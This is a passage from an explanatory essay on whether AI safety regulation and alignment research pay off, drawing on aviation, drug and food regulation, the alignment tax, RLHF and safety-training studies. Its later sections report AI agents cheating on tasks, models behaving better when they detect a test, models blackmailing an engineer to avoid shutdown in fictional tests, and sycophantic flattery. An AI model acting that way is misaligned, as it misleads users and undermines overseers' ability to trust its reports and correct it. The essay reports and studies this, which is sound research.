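Nobody can yet do this calculation for an AI model. Its parts have no known failure rates, and a second copy of the model is a poor backup because it is likely to have the same flaw. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together, so their failures were clearly not independent.

The alternative is to test the whole system many times. If *n* trials produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model does something dangerous in fewer than one task in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. A company could run that many, but the result would hold only for tasks like those in the test, and a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

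Deliberate attackers also make aviation harder to compare with AI. The FAA certifies aircraft assuming that the crew want to land safely, and governments deal with hijackers separately, through passenger screening and locked cockpit doors. Two of Amodei's four risks, cyberattacks and biological weapons, largely concern people who will search for requests the testers did not try.

Aircraft certification can also be much slower than AI development. The smallest 737 MAX, the 737-7, first flew in 2018 and received its certificate in 2026. A frontier model can be out of date within months, so even a one-year test would amount to a ban on current models.

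Amodei acknowledges that a fixed list of tests could go wrong. Under Anthropic's own voluntary rules, he reports, requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. The supersonic ban was a similarly fixed rule, and it lasted 52 years before a president ordered its repeal. A law that set out what testers must look for, and let them change their methods, would stay useful longer than one that listed the tests. But it would also give testers more discretion, and companies fear giving that discretion to political appointees.

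None of this prevents AI regulation from starting. Aviation regulators had no billion-hour standard in 1926 either, and they have learned much of what they know from investigating crashes. AI regulators could also learn from accidents, except any that leave no survivors to study them. Amodei expects that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter measures.

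Independent investigation and confidential reporting are the parts of the aviation system that AI could copy without an agreed definition of a safe model. Amodei's list includes a requirement that companies report incidents but no equivalent of the NTSB. OpenAI could redact what Wijk and colleagues wrote about the Hugging Face attack, whereas an airline cannot redact what the NTSB writes.

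## Has safety regulation in general enlarged markets or shrunk them?

Opponents of AI regulation tend to cite nuclear power, while supporters tend to cite aviation. Economists have a more general theory of when safety rules help an industry grow, based on what buyers can't see about a product.

### When a certificate is worth its cost

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how bad products can drive out good ones when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. (A lemon is American slang for a bad used car.) Suppose half the products in a market are safe. A safe one is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $70 to make, while an unsafe one is worth $20 and costs $10. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer at most the average value, $60. Makers of safe products would lose $10 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only unsafe products remain, and offer no more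 than $20.

Now suppose an inspector will certify a safe product for $15. The product then costs $85 in all and sells for up to $100, so safe products return to the market, and each sale leaves $15 for the buyer and seller to share. If the certificate costs $40, a safe product costs $110 and nobody will make one. The trade in unsafe products then continues if certification is voluntary, but compulsory certification ends the market, because unsafe products fail the inspection and safe ones cost more than buyers will pay.

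Making the certificate compulsory matters even at $15. If 100 makers have one product each and there is no certificate, only the 50 unsafe products sell, for a total gain of $500. With a voluntary certificate, all 100 products sell and the gain is $1,250. With a compulsory one, only the 50 safe products sell and the gain is $750. Compulsory certification therefore reduces the total gain by $500 compared with voluntary certification, which is worthwhile only if each unsafe product does more than $10 of harm to people other than its buyer.

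The problem also disappears if enough products are safe to begin with. When a share *s* of them is safe, buyers will offer

100*s* + 20(1 − *s*),

which reaches $70 once *s* is 62.5%. Above that share, safe makers stay in business without any certificate.

All this applies only to faults that buyers cannot find for themselves. The economic historian Marc Law distinguishes experience goods, whose quality people learn by using them, from credence goods, whose quality they may never learn. Shoppers who dislike the taste of a syrup can buy another brand next time, so the maker loses sales without a regulator stepping in. But nineteenth-century shoppers could not tell whether the maker had diluted maple syrup with cheap glucose.

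### Approval rules that create confidence

A certificate gives buyers information the seller already has. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, instead studied regulators who make companies find out things they did not know themselves. In their model, a company is unsure how good its product is and can pay for experiments whose results everyone sees. A regulator with a slightly higher standard than the company's then approves or rejects the product.

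Suppose a drug has worked in four trials out of ten and the regulator requires an expected success rate of 41%. Without the rule, the company would start selling. Under the rule, it has to run another trial. A success raises the estimate to 5/11, or 45%, and the drug can go on sale. A failure lowers it to 4/11, or 36%. In both cases doctors learn something they would otherwise have had to discover by treating patients.

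Customers in the model try one product at a time and switch when it disappoints them. Because they know more about regulated products, they move to the better ones sooner and buy more. This holds even if the rule hardly improves the average product and customers do not mind risk. It depends, however, on switching being costly. If customers could switch freely, they would have reason to like uncertainty, since they could keep only the products that turned out well.

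An earlier version of the paper, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009), adds the further conditions that people must trust the regulator and be able to see the test results with little effort or expense. The model leaves out many of the costs of regulation, as well as products that injure their users, so Carpenter and colleagues do not present it as sufficient reason to set up a new regulator.

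### Fewer new drugs, more drug sales

The best-known evidence against safety rules comes from American medicine. In 1937 a liquid drug made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and from 1938 companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused deformities in thousands of European babies, Congress also required proof that new drugs worked. It ended the rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within sixty days.

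The economist Sam Peltzman assessed the 1962 law in 1973. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs responded to demand, including the number of prescriptions. He then predicted how many drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Econlib, an economics website, gives his figures as an average of 43 effective new drugs a year in the decade before the law and 16 a year afterwards. He estimated that the loss of good drugs far outweighed the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and that the net effect was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

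Nobody disputes that the number of new drugs fell, but the law may be only part of the reason. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more cautious under any law, and advances in toxicology made testing more expensive. Peltzman's method attributes the effects of all these causes to regulation.

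To separate the American law's effect from other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. New drugs became rarer in Britain too, so some of the American decline probably had other causes. But much of Britain's decline was in drugs discovered in America, so the American law may have reduced the supply in both countries.

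Later research has not settled the size of the effect. Law reports that the economic historian Peter Temin placed much of the decline before 1962, while Steven Wiggins found in 1981 that the approval process had reduced the supply of new medicines. An average of 44 new drugs a year appeared in 1959–62 and 17 a year in 1963–66. These four-year averages show no decline before 1962, but a decline that began in 1960 or 1961 might not be visible in them.

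Some critics now go further than Peltzman did. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who blame the 1962 law for "six decades of lost lives". In their 2024 Cato Institute article, they write that they know of no study showing that drugs are safer today than in the thalidomide era. They also point out that the law mainly concerned whether drugs work. The FDA already had power over safety and had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 rules. But caution does seem to make drugs somewhat safer. Law cites evidence that faster approvals in recent decades have led to more adverse reactions.

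Peltzman measured the flow of new drugs, not the size of the market. Sales data from Grabowski and colleagues imply that Americans spent about $2.0 billion on prescription drugs in 1961 and $4.4 billion in 1971, while consumer prices rose by only about a third. Over the same period, recently introduced drugs' share of sales fell from 20% to 5.5%. Much else could explain the market's growth, including the start of Medicare and Medicaid in the mid-1960s, so it does not prove that the law made patients more confident. But the two trends together mean that Carpenter and Peltzman could both be right, with regulation increasing confidence in tested products and discouraging the development of new ones.

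That should make safety advocates uncomfortable, because the abundance narrative is mostly about cures and inventions that do not exist yet. A rule could make today's AI products more popular and still delay those cures and inventions, which matter most.

### Steamboats, food, cars, wiring and crops

Steamboats were among the first machines that the US government regulated for safety. The commissioner of patents counted 233 boiler explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people. An 1838 law required owners to have boilers inspected, but it did not say what inspectors should test, and explosions continued. In 1852 Congress required pressure tests and licences for pilots and engineers, and fewer people died in explosions afterwards. The industry had already grown despite the danger, from fewer than 20 steamboats on the western rivers in 1817 to several hundred by 1850.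 After 1852 railways took a growing share of passengers, so nobody can tell whether safer boilers attracted any.

The best evidence that rules enlarged a market comes from food. In the late nineteenth century nearly every American state passed a law against adulterated or falsely labelled food, though only about half of these laws assigned enforcement to a particular agency. *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation* (Law 2003) tested two explanations for the laws. One was that makers of traditional foods wanted only to keep out cheaper rivals, which should have raised prices and led people to buy less. The other was that the laws helped people judge what they were buying, which should have led them to buy more. The evidence fitted the second explanation better, and according to Carpenter and colleagues, people in states with these laws consumed more of the regulated foods.

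The federal Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 is harder to judge because few scholars have studied its effect on markets (Law and Libecap, 2006, *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*). Officials improved many foods, mostly by giving manufacturers technical advice and certifying their products. They failed to control patent medicines, which had alarmed the public most, because after 1912 they had to prove that a seller of false cures intended to defraud. Federal work on livestock disease had clearer results. *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law, 2024) reports an estimate that eliminating Texas fever, a cattle disease, brought benefits worth 9 to 20 times the cost.

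The American car market grew under safety rules, but demand for safety was probably not the reason. Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars in 1966, when about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By 2023 the figure was about 1.3, and Americans were driving more than three times as far in total. But the death rate had been falling for decades before the law, and a larger and richer population would have driven more anyway. Drivers also showed little interest in protection. Only about one in seven wore a seat belt in the early 1980s. Regulators required new cars from the 1974 model year not to start until the people in front had buckled up, and drivers disliked the requirement so much that Congress banned it within about a year.

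Electrical goods are an example of safety certification without a law. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded what became Underwriters Laboratories with money from fire insurers, who had good reason to fund testing because they covered the losses from fires. Its engineers tested wiring and appliances, and manufacturers could put its mark on those that passed. The share of American homes with electricity rose from 8% in 1907 to 68% in 1930. Much of that growth was due to cheaper power, but testing evidently did not prevent it. Testing also cost each buyer little, since one test of a design covers every copy the factory makes.

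Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe are the clearest case of strict rules failing to create confidence. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004 and required labels on GM food. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products instead of labelling them. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In the United States, GM varieties cover more than 90% of the land planted with maize and soybeans.

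European opposition to GM food began without a GM accident. British ministers had insisted that beef was safe to eat, but in 1996 they had to admit that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. After that, many Europeans did not believe officials who called a food safe, and they took the GM label as a warning. Europe kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, because meat from animals fed on it needs no GM label.

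### Why such histories mislead

People usually choose these examples to make a point. Safety advocates pick industries that are both regulated and large. Few people study industries that regulation stopped before they had any customers, or products that became both safe and popular without special rules.

Even if the cases were chosen fairly, most would lack a comparison, as the history of American aviation does. The better studies compare places that had different rules at the same time, as Law did with state food laws. Grennan and Town, in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, similarly use the differences between American and European testing requirements for medical devices. Most of the cases that people cite in debates about AI have no such comparison to support them.

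An industry's support for a rule is also weak evidence that the rule helped it grow, because established firms, like the early airlines, may hope the rule will hurt their competitors. In 1886 dairy farmers got Congress to tax margarine at two cents a pound and charge each manufacturer $600 a year. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted food laws that would disadvantage cheaper blends, and Law and Libecap found that senators from those distillers' states were about 40 percentage points more likely to support the bills of 1903 and 1906, other things being equal. Much of the market was at stake, since the Cato Institute reports estimates that 50–90% of the whiskey then on sale was blended or otherwise altered.

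Still, a rule can serve an established firm and its customers at once. The big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1891 because it would help them sell meat abroad, where buyers had no way to check on a slaughterhouse in Illinois. This is why Law warns against treating an industry's support as proof that it has captured the regulator. The important questions are whether people end up buying more and which firms are left to sell to them. For example, Grabowski and Vernon report in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became concentrated in large multinational companies after the drug rules tightened.

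### Does AI resemble the cases that worked?

Rules and certificates most plausibly enlarged markets where buyers cared about a fault they could not detect, an inexpensive test could detect it, and people trusted the tester. Food labels and tests of electrical goods came close to meeting all three conditions. Other cases fell short because steamboat passengers bought tickets without insisting on a safe boiler, and European shoppers did not trust the officials.

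AI has both kinds of fault. A programmer soon finds out whether a model writes code that works, so bad models lose customers even without regulation. But the programmer cannot easily tell whether an outsider could trick the model into handing over passwords, or what the company does with uploaded documents. Many Americans who avoid chatbots say they worry about their personal information, so a credible privacy certificate might persuade some of them to use one.

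Buyers will not pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. A rule against such help can be right because it protects other people, and a ban on the unsafe products in Akerlof's market can be right for the same reason. But the rule would not enlarge the market, and safety advocates who promise that it will are using the wrong argument for a good policy.

The cost of testing per user depends heavily on how many users a company has. One test covers every copy of a model, as it does for a toaster. If an evaluation costs $10 million, a company with 100 million users pays ten cents per user, while a company with 10,000 users pays $1,000 per user, enough to end the market for its product. Large AI companies can therefore afford rules that would ruin small ones, and lawmakers who want to avoid this have to exempt small developers or pay for the tests. As the drug law shows,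 delay is also a burden, and it could be a larger one than the cost of testing for an industry whose products go out of date in months.

For the gravest risks, no test can yet support a promise of safety like the one made for airliners. Narrower certificates are possible, such as one confirming that a company deletes its customers' data when it says it does. A certificate broader than its test could justify might succeed until the first failure, but would then leave buyers as suspicious as Europeans were of their food regulators. American regulators would start at a disadvantage because most of the public already doubts that they can regulate AI well.

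Carpenter's confidence effect should also be weaker for AI products that people can quickly try and abandon, such as most chatbots, than for those that are hard to abandon, such as a model that a hospital has to rebuild its records system around.

People who cannot get an approved product may use an unapproved one instead. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the fast approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, and argues that studies of drug regulation must count the unproven remedies people use while they wait. Someone waiting for an approved AI model can download one that no regulator has examined. If many people did so, a strict approval rule would shrink the market for tested AI without much changing the total amount of AI in use.

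## Does alignment research pay for itself in capability?

If the capability claim is right, companies need no law or certificate to make them do alignment research, because it improves their products.

Researchers discuss the question in terms of the alignment tax, the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The entry for Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The cost can take the form of developers' time, computing power or lost performance, as LessWrong's *alignment tax* page explains. If two systems cost the same to build, the tax is

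*T* = *U* − *A*,

where *U* is the performance of the best unaligned system a company could build for that money and *A* is the performance of an aligned one. At zero, the company loses nothing by aligning its model. A negative tax means that no unaligned system at that price performs as well as the aligned one, so even a company that cared only about performance would choose alignment.

Whether alignment research pays for itself depends on what the same money would have achieved if spent on ordinary improvements. Suppose $10 million of alignment research raises a model's test score from 70 to 72. If the company could have reached 75 by spending the $10 million on ordinary improvements, the alignment tax is 3 points, and a company in a hurry will skip the research. Most published measurements compare a model before and after alignment training, so they can't rule out such a tax.

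### Training on human preferences

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next word of a text, and it often continued a request instead of answering it. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further by reinforcement learning, using those predictions as the reward. They called the resulting models InstructGPT, and the method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

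The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. The last stage of training the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3.

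Alignment training at first made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the training recovered most of the lost performance. Ouyang and colleagues cared about this loss, called an "alignment tax", because they thought companies might not adopt a technique with a high one.

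Their result is good evidence that training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful. It doesn't show much about the effect of training a model to refuse them, because the researchers let InstructGPT carry out harmful requests. When asked outright for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The contractors' preference for the small model shows only that it made better use of what it had learned, not that it had learned more than the large one.

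Training on preferences can also go wrong, because people like flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model agreed with users too readily and praised their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other rewards that limited flattery. The few users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

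OpenAI withdrew the update although no law required it to, which suggests that misaligned behaviour can be bad for business. But it acted after users had noticed the flattery and mocked it in public. OpenAI might have kept subtler flattery that users enjoyed without noticing, and even counted it as an improvement.

### The case for a negative tax

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, made the boldest version of the capability claim in September 2024. Its post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, argues that some alignment techniques make a model better than any unaligned alternative, and that researchers should look for more of them. The best imaginable technique would remove the risk of human extinction and improve performance so much that every company would have to use it to stay competitive.

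The main evidence comes from RLHF. All the leading companies use it, including some that, in AE Studio's view, hardly care about alignment, and GPT-4 is far more useful with it than without. The post also quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic found that training models to be helpful and harmless made large ones more capable but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. Another example is OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It was better than its predecessors at problems with many steps and scored four times as high on a hard test of resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to make a model break its rules.

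AE Studio had also surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. These answers show that many of them think the two goals are compatible, which is a much weaker claim than that alignment research advances capabilities enough to make up for the resources it uses.

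A commenter on the post raised a more serious problem. Raters in RLHF reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. The commenter suspected that if they rewarded only helpfulness, the model would be no less capable and perhaps more so. In that case, RLHF improves capability overall because the gain from helpfulness training outweighs any loss from harmlessness training, and a company could keep the first and drop the second. The authors replied, correctly, that RLHF had done far more for GPT-4 than stop it from using rude words, but this does not show that harmlessness training makes a model more capable.

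Another commenter pointed out that alignment work might make AI more useful on average but still leave safe advanced AI harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. The authors agreed, and their post calls the idea of a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic".

Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, hopes for AI systems whose own goals include the interests of others. He suspects such systems might be more capable, because many important social skills may depend on the same foundation. But skilled fraudsters also understand other people very well, so these skills may not require concern for others' interests.

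### What refusals did to reasoning

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how safety training affects reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version of the training data, a short, fixed passage of reasoning came before each refusal. In the other, called SafeChain, the reasoning before each response was long. The researchers then tested the model on mathematics and science questions, and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

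| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable and much less safe. Training it on short refusals then made it very safe, but worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point for each point of reduction in harmful answers, compared with half a point for short refusals.

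The loss in capability varied by model. After training on SafeChain, a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 lost only about one point on the science test, perhaps because the SafeChain examples came from a related model, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points on that test and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

Some of the differences are small. One of the three tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point loss on it is a difference of three questions. The definition of harm is also broad. One of the sample questions asks for the F-word in Spanish, which s1.1-32B answered correctly before SafeChain training and incorrectly afterwards, without refusing either time.

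More important, Huang and colleagues added safety in a separate final stage that contained only safety examples. InstructGPT's developers had avoided most of their losses by mixing other material into the same stage. The experiment therefore shows that safety training done crudely can greatly reduce a model's capability, which matters to a small company that plans to add refusals quickly to a free model. It is weaker evidence about companies that train for safety and reasoning together.

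Better methods have since reduced the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier methods still left a slight loss. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026, when *SAVeR²* (2026) proposed training on safety examples of moderate difficulty with rewards that a program can check. It defines the tax as any fall in reasoning performance after safety training, and as zero if performance stays the same or rises. Using a definition that cannot record a gain suggests that the goal was to avoid a loss, and that safety training probably does not reliably improve reasoning.

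### Agents that cheat

The claim that alignment research improves capability looks stronger when the fault harms the customer. An agent that fakes its results, for example, is both misaligned and bad at its job. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In one, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deletes a large file that another team is still using.

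*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Some of the most capable models on the market are therefore among the most honest in this test, so honesty can't reduce capability much. Anthropic's and Google's newer models also cheated less than some of their older ones, such as Claude Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1% of runs.

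The ranking doesn't show that honesty made these models more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money than most of their rivals for every kind of research, and they could have spent it on honesty and capability separately. The estimates are also rough, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. And Google's newest models were among the best at resisting a different hazard, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

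A model may also behave better because it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. The experiment was quick and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. On peralice's wider benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although Gray Swan found no difference. Customers pay for honesty in real work, and a model that is honest only when it recognises a test will be less honest there than its score suggests.

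Cheating also distorts measurements of the alignment tax. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests, and warns that a model can seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems honestly and passes another 15% by cheating, for a score of 75%. Alignment training then stops the cheating and raises honest solutions to 65%. The score falls by ten points even though the model has improved, so anyone who trusted the score would report a tax.

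### Faults that customers don't see

A customer can find out that an agent faked a result, but it is much harder to find out that the agent would blackmail someone in a situation that has not yet arisen. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, leading models sometimes attempted blackmail. In one fictional scenario, a model was given information that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him.

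*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. The researchers began with about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation, which reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text, it fell to about 1%.

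Another kind of training example has Claude advise a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so Claude itself faces no temptation. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. Training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the problem.

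The study did not report whether any of this made Claude more capable, so it can't show a negative alignment tax. It does suggest that the tax can be small, since 3 million tokens is very little compared with what a frontier model is trained on. Most of the work must have gone into finding out which 3 million tokens to use.

That expense also recurs. At the time of Claude 4, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, which had worked well for chatbots but failed when the models began to use tools and act on their own. New abilities may keep creating gaps in the training that companies have to find and fill.

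It is also hard to know how far such training generalizes. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company that trains a model only on the situations its customers encounter therefore can't count on it to behave well in others.

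Anthropic research from August 2026, reported by Faisal, gives the capability claim some support. In that research, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. If that holds generally, a company that tries to please its customers by stopping its agents from cheating may also prevent some misbehaviour that customers would never have noticed.

### Safety scores that measure capability

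Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a team led by the Center for AI Safety, asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety tests measure anything that ordinary AI progress would not improve anyway. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they could use it as a single measure of each model's general capability.

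They then ranked the models by that number and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe.

Two popular measures of alignment correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades the answers in 80 conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench measures capability about as well as a capability test does. A company can raise its score by training a bigger model and then announce the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

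The two rankings would also agree if alignment work made models more capable, as believers in the negative tax hold, but capability seems to raise the MT-Bench score without much help from alignment research. The benchmark's correlation with capability was 64.2% even among base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into chatbots, and some of the best base models beat many chat models.

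The sample ranged from tiny models to very large ones, which tends to make correlations high, and the link may be weaker among frontier models that are close in ability. Even so, the method helps to separate safety work that the industry will do anyway from work that it won't. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, more capable models did worse, so waiting for better models would not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery. Greater capability may not explain Gray Swan's results either, but applying the same calculation to the 20 models in its cheating test would show how closely honesty follows capability.

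### Work that pays and work that doesn't

Companies will do alignment research without encouragement when it makes their models more capable, as they did with RLHF. Such research may also speed up the race to build more powerful AI. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method as InstructGPT, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into the industry. Total harm can grow even as each system gets safer. If a new technique halves the rate at which agents break rules, but makes them useful enough to do four times as many jobs, they will break twice as many rules in total.

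AE Studio argues that companies will pursue more capable AI regardless, so it is better if they have to adopt safe methods to get it. This is a good reason to reach a given capability by an aligned route rather than an unaligned one, but a weaker reason to reach it sooner, unless the method improves safety faster than it adds danger.

Yet even alignment research that pays for itself may need public or charitable money at first. Competitors can copy a new technique, as they copied RLHF, and a company that expects to keep only a small part of the gain will spend too little on looking for one. One of Rosenblatt's later posts calls alignment the potential "clean energy" of AI. Governments subsidised solar power for decades before it became cheap enough to compete without subsidies in much of the world.

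Much of the work that safety advocates care about most doesn't pay for itself. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents uses computing power that could have done other work. A company wins few customers by refusing to help a stranger build a weapon, or by searching its models for a tendency to blackmail that might never appear. Christiano distinguishes two approaches to such costs, according to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page. Researchers can try to reduce the tax, or advocates can try to get companies to pay it, either by persuading them individually or by helping them agree that all of them will. A company that pays alone risks losing ground to rivals that don't, whether they are in California or China. Lawmakers could remove that risk among the companies they govern by making all of them pay, but they would need a reason other than the promise that safety pays for itself.

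## Can risk be answered by building defences instead of slowing down?

When an AI company skips safety work because it doesn't pay, everyone else can still prepare for what its models might do. Hospitals can secure their computers, and offices can clean their air. The argument for building defences is that enough of this work would keep people safe without anyone having to stop building AI.

### What d/acc means

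The best-known version of the claim that risk can be answered by building defences is *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that even a ten-year delay does great harm. But he doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead people to the right technologies. He argues that solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research.

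He called his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, as in e/acc, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The last refers to differential technological development, Bostrom's policy of speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He sorts defences into four kinds:

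- *Large-scale physical defence* is mostly resilient infrastructure, such as satellite internet. Buterin expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, so he wants people to be able to live without long ones.
- *Biological defence* includes air filters, tests of wastewater for pathogens, and vaccines that people can make quickly and locally.
- *Cyber defence* protects computers and data in cases where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is.
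- *Information defence* deals with scams and falsehoods, where they often disagree. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes on X, which favours corrections that users from across the political spectrum rate as helpful.

Buterin also expects these tools to make societies freer. People can manage without a strong protector where defence is easy, but they need one where attack is easy, and that protector may then stay in power for good. He contrasts Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep its very decentralised government, with the open Eurasian steppes, where conquest was easy. Similarly, secure computers would give governments less reason to spy on people to catch hackers, and fast vaccines would give them less reason to punish people for spreading a disease.

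The history is selective, since Afghanistan is also mountainous and hard to conquer, and the Taliban rule it. Castles were excellent defensive technology, but they protected lords from their own peasants as well as from invaders. Buterin (2025) accepts the point about castles in *d/acc*, since he says he wants defence like Switzerland's rather than feudal lords'. Easy defence helps whoever controls the defences, so decentralisation has to be a separate goal.

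### When AI helps both sides

The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. If an attacker must spend $10 to overcome each extra dollar of protection, the balance favours defence. AI often lowers both costs, so the outcome depends on which falls further and how quickly defenders can repair a weakness.

In a July 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that AI models that find flaws in software would eventually help defenders more than attackers. Attackers would have these models, but every developer would also run one before publishing any code, so the published code would probably have no bugs.

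That is plausible for new programs, because the developer gets to search first. Older software is harder to protect. When a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. Suppose they need 90 days to build an attack this way, and a hospital needs 60 days to install the fix. The hospital is safe, with 30 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital still takes 60, it is exposed for 59 days. If AI also lets the hospital test and install the fix within hours, it is safe again. (The numbers are invented.)

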